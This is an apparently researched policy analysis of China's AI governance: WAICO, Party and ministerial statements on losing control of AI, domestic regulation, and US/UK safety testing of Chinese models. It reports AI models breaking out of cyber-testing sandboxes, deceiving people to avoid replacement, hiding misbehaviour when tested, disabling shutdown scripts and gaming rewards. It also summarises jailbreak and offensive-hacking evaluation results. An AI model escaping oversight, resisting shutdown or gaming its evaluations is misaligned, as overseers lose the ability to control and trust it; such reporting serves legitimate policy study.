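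The organisation has two organs: a Council of member states, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that the Council can also set up working groups and admit non-member states as observers. The Council could therefore create a group on dangerous frontier models without amending the treaty. According to SESEC, the organisation's three priorities are building capacity, matching supply with demand, and helping the UN to play a larger role.

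The Council needs at least two-thirds of the members present to decide anything. The members first seek consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can carry a decision. If all 37 signatories ratified, a meeting would need 25 of them, and 17 votes could be enough. (Magliveras gives an example of 13 votes in a body of 29 members, but the figure should be 14, since the quorum would be 20 and two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14.) China has no special vote under these rules, so the other members could in principle outvote it, but China is the host and many of them joined because of what it can supply.

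Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, and the Council can take their wealth into account. WAICO may also earn money from cooperative projects and accept gifts from companies and individuals, but the Council must approve the gifts and make sure that they do not distort the organisation's aims. That safeguard will matter if a Chinese AI company offers money, because WAICO's job includes matching suppliers with customers.

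In Magliveras's account, members' clearest duty is to pay these contributions. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but must still pay what it owes. Magliveras thinks that WAICO might later issue binding principles without another treaty, and that the UN would then find them hard to ignore. That is possible, but the founding agreement itself sets no limits on AI development.

WAICO's founders made it a cooperation agency without the authority to harmonise safety standards or monitor compliance. After China proposed the organisation in 2025, a scholar writing on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog had suggested giving it both powers. The post cited the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

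### Members, absentees and the UN

SESEC puts 16 of the members in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa were among the first 29 signatories. The eight later signatories are Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Five of those eight signed together on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

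The United States, Britain, Japan and all the members of the European Union did not join the organisation. The EU already has its own AI law, and in May 2026 it ratified a convention on AI and human rights (Council of Europe, 2026). India was the only founding member of the BRICS group of emerging powers not to join, and it sent a fairly junior delegation to the conference. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* (India's World, 2026) attributes India's decision not to join to worries about Chinese influence over critical technologies and to the state of relations between the two countries. Thailand is not on SESEC's list of members either, although its prime minister attended the conference.

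Caixin Global (2026) reports that WAICO is an independent body outside the UN system. This departs from the 2023 Initiative, in which China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI. China still describes the UN as the main channel for governing AI, and the WAICO agreement refers to the UN's work. That work now includes a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras doubts that either can lead to binding rules. At the Dialogue, according to The Next Web, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs and Chinese officials presented their country's cheap open models as a public good; neither position called for slowing down.

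UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which gave WAICO some prestige and suggested that the UN's leadership was willing to work with it. But his presence did not make WAICO part of the UN or commit any UN member to its aims. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists him among the guests, separately from the representatives who signed. Caixin Global reports that at the conference Guterres praised China's development of open-source models and asked for mutually recognised national standards on testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. His requests on testing and liability were more specific than anything in the agreement's purposes.

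### A forum for excluded countries or a bid for influence

Most developing countries lack the chips, data and trained people to build advanced models, and had little part in writing the Western rules. India's World says that advanced economies drove the series of AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and reports that Beijing criticised the series for neglecting developing countries' priorities. Chinese scholars present WAICO as a remedy. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from CISS, a Tsinghua University research centre, introduces it as a way to strengthen the "representation and voice of Global South countries".

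These countries often want access from a forum rather than limits. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told a panel at the 2026 conference that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning", because countries first need to be able to seize the opportunities. That is a reasonable priority for a country with no frontier developers. It also suggests that the countries WAICO hopes to attract are unlikely to press for a slowdown.

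Sceptics expect China to gain more than its partners do. Basu thinks Beijing will use WAICO to form a consensus among friendly governments and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Basu also warns that a Chinese model, wherever people use it, might censor material on subjects such as the right to protest. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, argues in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that an institution can gradually shape what other countries accept as good practice by training officials and setting standards, even if it never replaces the older bodies.

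The economist Alicia García Herrero, another of the experts in the CEIAS collection, sees a commercial plan to make China's open-weight models the world's default and undercut the prices of closed American ones. The plan shows signs of working. India's World cites figures from OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, where people used 78 per cent more text from Chinese models than from American ones in the last week of June 2026. But García Herrero doubts whether the Chinese companies can make money, because nobody can charge much for a model that anyone may download.

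These readings are compatible, since a country can gain useful technology from China while China gains a customer and a vote. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, has given probably the best description so far of WAICO, which she sees mostly as an "institutionalized container" for projects that China was already running with individual countries. Xi's offers of training, regional centres and weather warnings fit that description well.

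Blablová also mentions that WAICO could improve safety if it led members to insist on better tests before adopting a model. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. Better tests would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to fix such weaknesses. That would reduce misuse, but it would not restrict how capable a model a Chinese company could train.

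### Whether restraint could work without Washington

The United States is not a member of WAICO. If WAICO's Council adopted a strict rule on frontier AI, the rule would bind China and many countries with no frontier developers, but no American company, so China would have little reason to vote for it.

The United States could in principle join, or take the smaller step of becoming an observer. Article 10 opens membership to all states, subject to the Council's approval, and a Chinese official at the 2026 conference invited every country to join, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). But the United States would be entering a body that its main rival designed and hosts, and in which most other members want faster access to AI. A working group that developed shared safety tests would be more realistic, because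 American laboratories could use good tests without their government joining anything.

China spent money and diplomatic effort on founding WAICO, but a government determined to win an AI race would also gladly pay for training courses and regional centres, because they would bring it customers and allies. The spending is good evidence that China wants to lead on AI governance, but almost no evidence of whether it would slow its own developers if the United States did the same.

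The promises to other members could make restraint a little harder. China has told 36 partners that it will help them obtain AI and build open-source ecosystems, and an agreement with Washington to stop releasing powerful open-weight models would disappoint some of them. A limit on training the most dangerous new systems would conflict less with these promises, since China could still share its existing models and run its courses. Such a bargain would have to come from direct talks between the two governments, and the official dialogue they announced in May 2026 is separate from WAICO.

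## Do China's leaders treat loss of control over AI as a real danger?

China's leaders have warned more and more openly since 2025 about losing control of AI, but they have not proposed slowing its development, and the remedies they do propose have barely changed. The gravest warning came in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay about risks to human survival. Two months earlier, the minister of state security had published a list of AI's dangers that was mostly about what hostile people might do with the technology.

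### Xi's instructions to the Politburo

Xi's remarks carry the most weight, especially those he makes to the Politburo. The Politburo holds regular study sessions, where an expert usually lectures and Xi then gives instructions. The session on 25 April 2025 was about AI. According to the official account, Xi told members that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and "unprecedented risks and challenges". He did not name the risks. He asked for laws, ethical guidelines and systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable".

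"Controllable" (可控) is less reassuring than it looks, because in the same session Xi used it in a stock phrase about chips and basic software, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), which means that China should own and control its technology instead of depending on foreign suppliers. Much of the session was about catching up, and Xi wanted China to face up to the gaps, redouble its efforts and use the whole nation's resources to master the core technologies. Nothing in the account suggests he wanted anyone to develop AI more slowly.

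By July 2026 he was more specific. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he called on countries to prevent loss of control and asked a question he had not raised at the Politburo session: "When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?" *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026), a column in the Party newspaper People's Daily, later quoted the passage to Chinese readers. That makes it hard to argue that the leadership regards the subject as foreign science fiction, although the speech itself was for an international audience.

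Party writers soon applied the speech to a real case. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan (2026) compared the models to a student who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong wrote that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI escaping control completely at 10 to 20 per cent, and that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong leaned towards Hinton's view, writing that more and more people see loss of control as a "real" risk.

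Zhong's commentary said the answer was "definitely not to refuse to develop and use AI", but to govern it faster while developing it. Zhong blamed the break-in on America's market-led policy and its low attention to safety, and criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it held back innovation. The comparison conveniently made China's approach look like the sensible middle, but the basic facts of the incident were not in dispute.

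### One sentence in *Qiushi*

Below Xi, the ranking depends on whether one goes by the speaker or the outlet. A minister writing under his own name outranks an unknown essayist, but *Qiushi* outranks nearly every other outlet where either could publish. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. The byline gives no post or institution and may be a pen name.

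The famous warning is a single sentence in a long essay by Qing Yuan. It follows a list of dangers that cross borders, including forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military AI that leaves commanders less time to decide. Qing Yuan then writes that, "more alarming still" (更令人警惕的是), frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and major risks "threatening human survival" (威胁人类生存) might even appear. The essay adds that no single country could handle such risks alone.

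In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI so quickly that their abilities far outpace human oversight. Qing Yuan named the danger that worries researchers who fear a catastrophe, rather than a milder problem such as biased algorithms or faulty robots.

The essay's proposals are much milder than its diagnosis. Qing Yuan wants:

- faster work on safety tools, such as methods for tracing software flaws and detecting deepfakes, and open sharing of the results;
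- flexible rules that each country can adapt, with "reasonable room for experiment" for industry and safety red lines that nobody may cross;
- computing power, training and simple applications for developing countries, and long-term dialogue on subjects such as autonomous weapons;
- cooperation that begins with easy subjects and builds trust for harder ones.

The red lines come closest to a limit on development, but Qing Yuan does not say where they lie. On pace, the essay treats slow governance as the problem. It argues that innovation and risk control should advance together, which means the rules must catch up with the technology.

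The proposed order of work also makes an early agreement on superintelligence harder. Qing Yuan would start with easy subjects, namely climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday public services. The danger the essay calls most alarming would presumably have to wait. Qing Yuan says joint risk assessment and controls on military AI are already stuck because trust between the great powers has fallen, and blames unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. Starting with easy subjects is a normal way to rebuild trust, but it suits a danger that is decades away better than one that already shows signs of emerging.

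To deal with escaping models, the essay calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and for keeping AI under human control at all times. Xi's instructions to the Politburo 19 months earlier included all four parts of that system, though the official account at the time mentioned only unspecified risks.

### How much the essay changes

*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post also says that the essay may express only the journal's own view, without changing policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down.

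Both views seem right, because the sentence in *Qiushi* can be the strongest of its kind and still bind nobody. The idea was not entirely new to the Chinese state, since version 3.0 of TC260's framework had mentioned risks to human survival two months earlier. But that was a technical document for engineers and regulators, while *Qiushi* tells Party officials how to think about policy. An official who raises loss of control at a meeting can now cite it without sounding eccentric.

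On 27 November the journal's website published *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a separate article that reprints the essay's account of the dangers, including the words about human survival, and refers readers to the original for the rest. The reprint is modest evidence that the editors noticed the warning when they first published it and did not regret it, but it doesn't show that the Politburo has adopted the same view.

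The meaning of the sentence is disputed. Some Chinese readers, jacquesthibs reports, take *zhineng baofa* as a looser "intelligence burst", which might mean only a period of rapid progress. Their reading is plausible because the usual Chinese term for the theory of an intelligence explosion is *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸). *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to grow out of contact with the physical world, through robots for example, rather than a sudden burst of self-improving software. Qing Yuan may not have meant to endorse the American theory. But the two translations differ only on how fast the change would come. In both, AI might form its own goals and threaten human survival.

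### The scientist who said it was better to slow down

The clearest call in the Party press for slower AI development came from a scientist. On 9 January 2026, the People's Daily printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) on page 7. It is a dialogue between the paper's commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Peng began by asking why so many prominent people had signed an international statement in October 2025 that called for a halt to work on superintelligence.

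Zeng answered that nobody should compare superintelligence with earlier tools, because it might think for itself and exceed human intelligence. Zeng called the core risk "alignment failure and loss of control" (对齐失败和失控). If a superintelligence's goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. Zeng pointed to experiments in which current language models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid their bad behaviour when they noticed they were being tested.

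Zeng also thought that the usual technical remedy, training a model with human feedback by rewarding the answers people prefer, would probably fail for superintelligence. He proposed building systems that develop empathy and moral intuition on their own. This is more an ambition than a method, and he did not explain how anyone would check that it had worked. He was more practical about institutions, calling for an international body with the power to act and asking developers never to weaken safeguards to improve performance.

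The dialogue ends with the argument that it is "better to slow down a bit" and make AI safe first than to chase quick success and lead society into irreversible danger, a line that hopeful foreign readers notice. The wording comes from *Superintelligence development* (2026), the translation China Daily published a month later with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry" and a note that the views did not necessarily represent its own. The People's Daily would hardly have printed the dialogue if the leadership considered slowing down unacceptable, but giving a scientist space to argue for it is far from adopting it.

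The translation also changed who was supposed to act. In the Chinese text, the greater duty to prevent reckless development falls on "developed countries that possess advanced technology" (掌握先进技术的发达国家). China officially counts itself as a developing country, so a Chinese reader would think first of the United States. Peng had likewise complained, when asking the question, that some developed countries had the accelerator pressed to the floor. China Daily's version refers only to countries with advanced AI technologies, which would include China. Someone who reads only the English might think the passage accepts shared responsibility, when the original mostly calls on other countries to act first.

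### What worries the minister of state security

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described a different set of dangers on 13 September 2026, in a magazine of the CAC. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial site, gives Chen's six risks in order:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
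2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster. Chen's examples are two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies collect more data, and careless Chinese users feed secrets to foreign AI products.
4. Countries that lead in AI use export controls and closed technology to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions make society harder to govern.
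6. AI transforms warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Most of these risks come from people, usually foreign ones. The fifth is partly about the technology itself, but there Chen is concerned with bias, public trust and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when a system makes the decision. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) observes that the essay doesn't mention human extinction.

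Chen also did not want China to hold back. His essay urges readers to "seize the initiative" (抢占先机) while recognising the risks and without compromising on safety. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) summarises his remedy as better AI governance, as part of the national security reforms in the current five-year plan.

Many foreign commentators read the essay as showing what Beijing really fears. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party rule* (2026) presents it as a warning about the Party's grip on power. Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026), which introduces a French translation, argues that the Party worries most about its command of the political process. It also argues that Chinese leaders and technology bosses had stayed quiet about runaway AI while their American counterparts were calling for a slowdown.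 The Straits Times piece, by the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, similarly argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart before any rogue machine can.

That is probably a fair account of Chen's priorities, but it is weaker evidence about the wider leadership. A minister whose job is to catch spies and protect the regime will write about spies and threats to the regime. In the same week, the CAC's standards committee released version 3.0 of its framework, which describes models that disable shutdown scripts. The CAC thus gave space to both fears within days and directed each to the people who deal with it.

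The same word can refer to either fear. Li Zhengwei (2026), in *人工智能时代更应绷紧网络安全之弦*, a commentary in the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, warned that week of "extreme loss-of-control risks" (极端失控风险). Li was describing an AI agent with wide permissions that criminals hijack and use to attack other systems. The agent's owner has lost control of it, but it is still under human control because a criminal is giving it orders.

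### "Fearmongering"

Chen's essay came out a few days after several American warnings about AI. On 9 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) recounts both statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed.

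Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing dismissed some of these warnings as "fearmongering" and regarded the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) similarly contrasts Chen's worries about stability with the rejection of a slowdown. This is worse for the prospect of mutual restraint than silence would have been, because China had a chance to welcome the idea and turned it down.

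The Chinese press did report the warnings, however. The nationalist tabloid Global Times covered them on 10 September under a headline about a "doomsday warning". Its article, translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026), said the researchers feared that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade but did not regard the danger as imminent.

Suspicion of the messengers explains the rebuff better than disbelief in the danger does. *Qiushi*'s website called loss of control a real risk in July, and the journal warned of threats to human survival in November, so officials who found the idea absurd in September would have disagreed with what the Party's press published before and after. Some Chinese engineers share the suspicion. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote in a widely shared blog post, translated in *How Chinese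 AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), that everyone should have cheap and open access to the most advanced AI, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could not be trusted to provide it. To someone with that view, a proposal from Anthropic to slow frontier AI development looks like a leading company asking its rivals to stop catching up.

Company leaders proposed the slowdown in September, and Washington had not offered to stop if Beijing did. China's refusal therefore doesn't show how Beijing would answer a reciprocal offer from the US government, though the habit of treating such calls as a trick would make it harder to win support for any offer.

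Smith concluded that someone still needed to make China "properly scared". Sheehan gives a more useful account of why its leaders were not. He told Thompson that people in America treat every safety incident and every solved mathematical problem as a sign that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans in all areas, is approaching. China's leaders see AI as something that improves many industries, and they judge each new piece of evidence without assuming that it points to general intelligence. If Sheehan is right, incidents should influence them more than arguments do. The Hugging Face break-in, the shutdown cases in the framework and then the *Qiushi* essay fit that pattern, though three texts in five months are limited evidence.

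### Whether political fears could produce the same restraints

The Party could keep political control over AI, deciding what it says and who may use it, even if people lost control of the system itself and could no longer correct or stop it. For example, a chatbot might give the approved answer to every political question and still hide its real abilities from its testers.

Some safeguards against hijacking would also help if an AI agent went wrong on its own. Chen worries that outsiders could remotely take over popular open-source agents, such as one nicknamed "Lobster". Narrower permissions, a record of every action and a reliable way to switch an agent off would help in both cases, so even party officials who care only about keeping AI obedient would have reason to pay for them.

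Models that are good at hacking are a harder case. Chen's fear of Claude Mythos gives China a reason to want limits, and because American companies lead in such models, a joint limit would restrain the United States first. But the same fear is a reason to build a Chinese equivalent as fast as possible, which is the obvious response without a deal. The export controls and military AI that Chen complains about also give China a reason to build, because a country that feels threatened by a rival's technology rarely chooses to have less of its own.

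The two fears lead to different conclusions about training more capable models, which most advocates of a pause want to stop. A powerful new system that stays inside a Chinese laboratory, used only by vetted staff, cannot spread rumours or organise protests. It might even help the security services prevent them. For political control, it is nearly ideal. But if the worried researchers are right, it could be the most dangerous system in the country, because it might deceive its testers or break out as OpenAI's models did. Qing Yuan's sentence and Zeng's interview both include a reason to stop training such a system, but Chen's list does not.

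## Does China hold back its own AI developers?

By early December 2026 China had strict rules on what content its AI companies' public products could produce, but no rule on how capable a model they could build. The government is not known to have stopped any model for fear of a catastrophe. In the closest case, it was a company, the Beijing developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), that delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because the model was good at hacking. In the same year Chinese companies published the weights of several of their strongest models, with the government's encouragement.

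### What the rules test for

The most important binding rule dates from August 2023, when the CAC and six other agencies brought the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services into force. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any popular chatbot could, the company has to register it before launch, in roughly these steps:

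1. The company tests its own model against the 31 risks in the national standard.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, together with its test questions and a list of the keywords it blocks.
3. The office tries out the model and passes the case to the national CAC, which decides whether to register the service.

The CAC can therefore keep a product off the Chinese market. It uses this power mainly to control content, since the standard does not cover a system escaping human control. The Measures also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public, so a powerful model that stays inside a laboratory needs no registration.

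Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-made content with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the CAC punished several apps in 2026 for breaking this rule, including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI. Both belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, so the regulator is evidently willing to confront one of the country's biggest AI developers. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also reports tougher enforcement that year, driven by labelling and new rules for particular sectors. But labels only tell people that a picture or text came from a machine, and don't affect how dangerous the AI is.

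The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. It commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, training data and computing power, and to better monitoring of AI's risks. These commitments do not require developers to pass any test. China also has an emergency standard for AI incidents. According to AI Safety in China, it sorts incidents into three types and four levels of severity but does not explicitly cover the dangers of frontier models.

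Rules on AI agents come closer to addressing the fear of losing control. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies jointly issued guidelines requiring developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks and leave the final decision with the user. A standards report on agents has since proposed eight new standards, including one on testing, with six of the eight planned for the next year or two. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report's main concerns are practical, such as data leaks and agents using tools without permission, but it also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.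 The ban on AI partners for minors mentioned in that title suggests that the government will ban an AI product outright if it objects strongly enough to the social effects.

China's courts have added some pressure on AI developers. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) explains a Supreme People's Court opinion on who pays when AI causes harm. For software-only generative AI, the victim must show that the provider was at fault, though providers owe a higher duty of care for more autonomous systems. The standard is stricter for robots. These rules give companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but they would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

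| Measure | What it checks | Could it stop a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Measures (2023) | Political and other harmful content in public services | It can block a public launch, but includes no test for loss of control |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Whether AI-made content carries a label | No |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Nothing specific; the state must monitor AI risks | No |
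| Emergency standard | The type and severity of an incident | Only after something has gone wrong |
| Agent guidelines (2026) | Whether developers can interrupt a misbehaving agent | It might stop an agent in use, but not the training of a stronger one |
| Planned AI law and life-cycle standards | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The last row refers to an announcement by the NDRC, the planning agency, on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its high-technology department, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards and ethical rules for every stage of an AI system, from development to use. Developers would have to manage risks better and disclose dangers, incidents and vulnerabilities without being asked. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), the main account of the press conference, calls this a "safety valve" and one of the most comprehensive frameworks in the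 world.

That praise is premature, because nobody has yet seen the law. A Foreign Ministry official had already told a UN meeting in August that China was accelerating its research into AI legislation. Much of Wang's announcement was also about making the rules less burdensome for companies, which would get transition periods, compliance guidance, and "sandboxes" for experimenting under lighter rules. Wang promised that China would keep encouraging open AI development throughout the current five-year plan.

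Still, standards that cover a model's whole life cycle could apply to training, which the 2023 Measures do not regulate. A duty to disclose incidents would also help another government judge whether Chinese developers were keeping an agreement, if Beijing shared what it learned. Wang did call on countries to coordinate how they disclose vulnerabilities.

### What Chinese companies have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed the public safety pledge of December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw it as a sign of "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in China and the United States. China Media Project quotes him but argues that the Party's own goals for AI severely constrain what individual companies and scientists can do. The pledge has no penalties, so it is weak evidence of restraint unless the signatories also name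 the point at which they would stop.

The most serious Chinese attempt to name that point came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Their 2025 framework covers seven dangers:

- hacking
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

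The framework sets a "yellow line" for each danger, which gives early warning, and a "red line", which nobody should cross. A model below the yellow line needs only routine monitoring. If a model is between the lines, its developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who uses it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, release, or both. The laboratory tested recent frontier models and found that none had crossed a red line.

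This is close to the conditional pause that many worried researchers want, and a Chinese state-backed laboratory helped write it. But it doesn't bind DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, the companies behind the strongest open Chinese models.

American companies have published more. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller safety frameworks, which they prepared as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. But the index finds that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker, and it urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. A Chinese official could reasonably remain unconvinced that these companies would stop.

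Chinese companies tend to work on whatever their regulators check. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes regulators who concentrate more on political content than on catastrophic misuse, and laboratories that treat safety as a matter of compliance. Official testing is slowly expanding beyond content. CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In July 2026 the authorities also began building a safety benchmark for large models. The benchmark focuses mainly on data leaks and hallucinations, according to the journalist Richard Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

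Loss of control was a low priority by choice, at least until recently. AI Safety in China reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank may rank it higher now, since that assessment came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before version 3.0 of TC260's framework.

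Concordia AI has tried to fill the gap with a public monitor of frontier models. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It began in 2025 by tracking models from 15 leading developers worldwide for risks from hacking, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. By May 2026 Concordia had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia's AI Safety in China has also noted some recent company efforts, including a new safety department at ByteDance and work by DeepSeek to stop its agents from gaming their rewards.

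### What outside testers found

Government testers in the United States and Britain have measured the effects of these efforts. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation that found security weaknesses and censorship in DeepSeek's models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models on its own computers and compared them with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used jailbreak prompts that anyone can find online, the DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other forbidden tasks in 95 to 100 per cent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for the American models.

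The DeepSeek models were therefore both censored and easy to misuse. CAISI has since treated these as separate subjects, and its later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking includes a score for how closely a model follows the Communist Party's positions. A developer that can train a model to avoid forbidden political topics could presumably put similar effort into stopping it from writing malware. The law gave Chinese developers a reason to censor their models, but they had much less reason to prevent misuse.

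Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, both with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The test differed from the one for DeepSeek, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the improvement looks real.

GLM-5.2's safeguards failed when requests didn't state a harmful purpose. CAISI gave the model ten tasks that required building a working attack on a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each task allowed up to 300 messages, and the model never refused. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and in how much detail, not whether its answers were correct or would have helped anyone make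 a weapon. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July 2026. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the kinds of offensive hacking the testers tried. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart.) One test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed it six and seven times out of ten. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so a real company would be harder to attack.

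In August Kimi K3 also broke out of a British government cyber-testing environment, according to the American security firm Frontier Security. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) notes that models from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved in similar breaches.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these comparisons. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, though British officials took part in the Kimi K3 tests and anyone with enough computing power can repeat tests on published weights. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models from their weights alone, but in its safeguard tests it used the American companies' finished services, with any extra filters switched on. Z.ai's own service might refuse more requests, so the comparison is not a fair measure of how careful Z.ai is with its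 customers. It is still the right comparison for judging what happens once the weights are public, because a criminal would not install Z.ai's filters.

The Chinese think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also found the same weakness. It tested coding models and concluded that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

### A policy of faster AI

Safety rules developed slowly while the state promoted AI development and adoption. The AI+ initiative set targets of 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that China increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, encouraging its spread and pursuing self-sufficiency from chips to applications.

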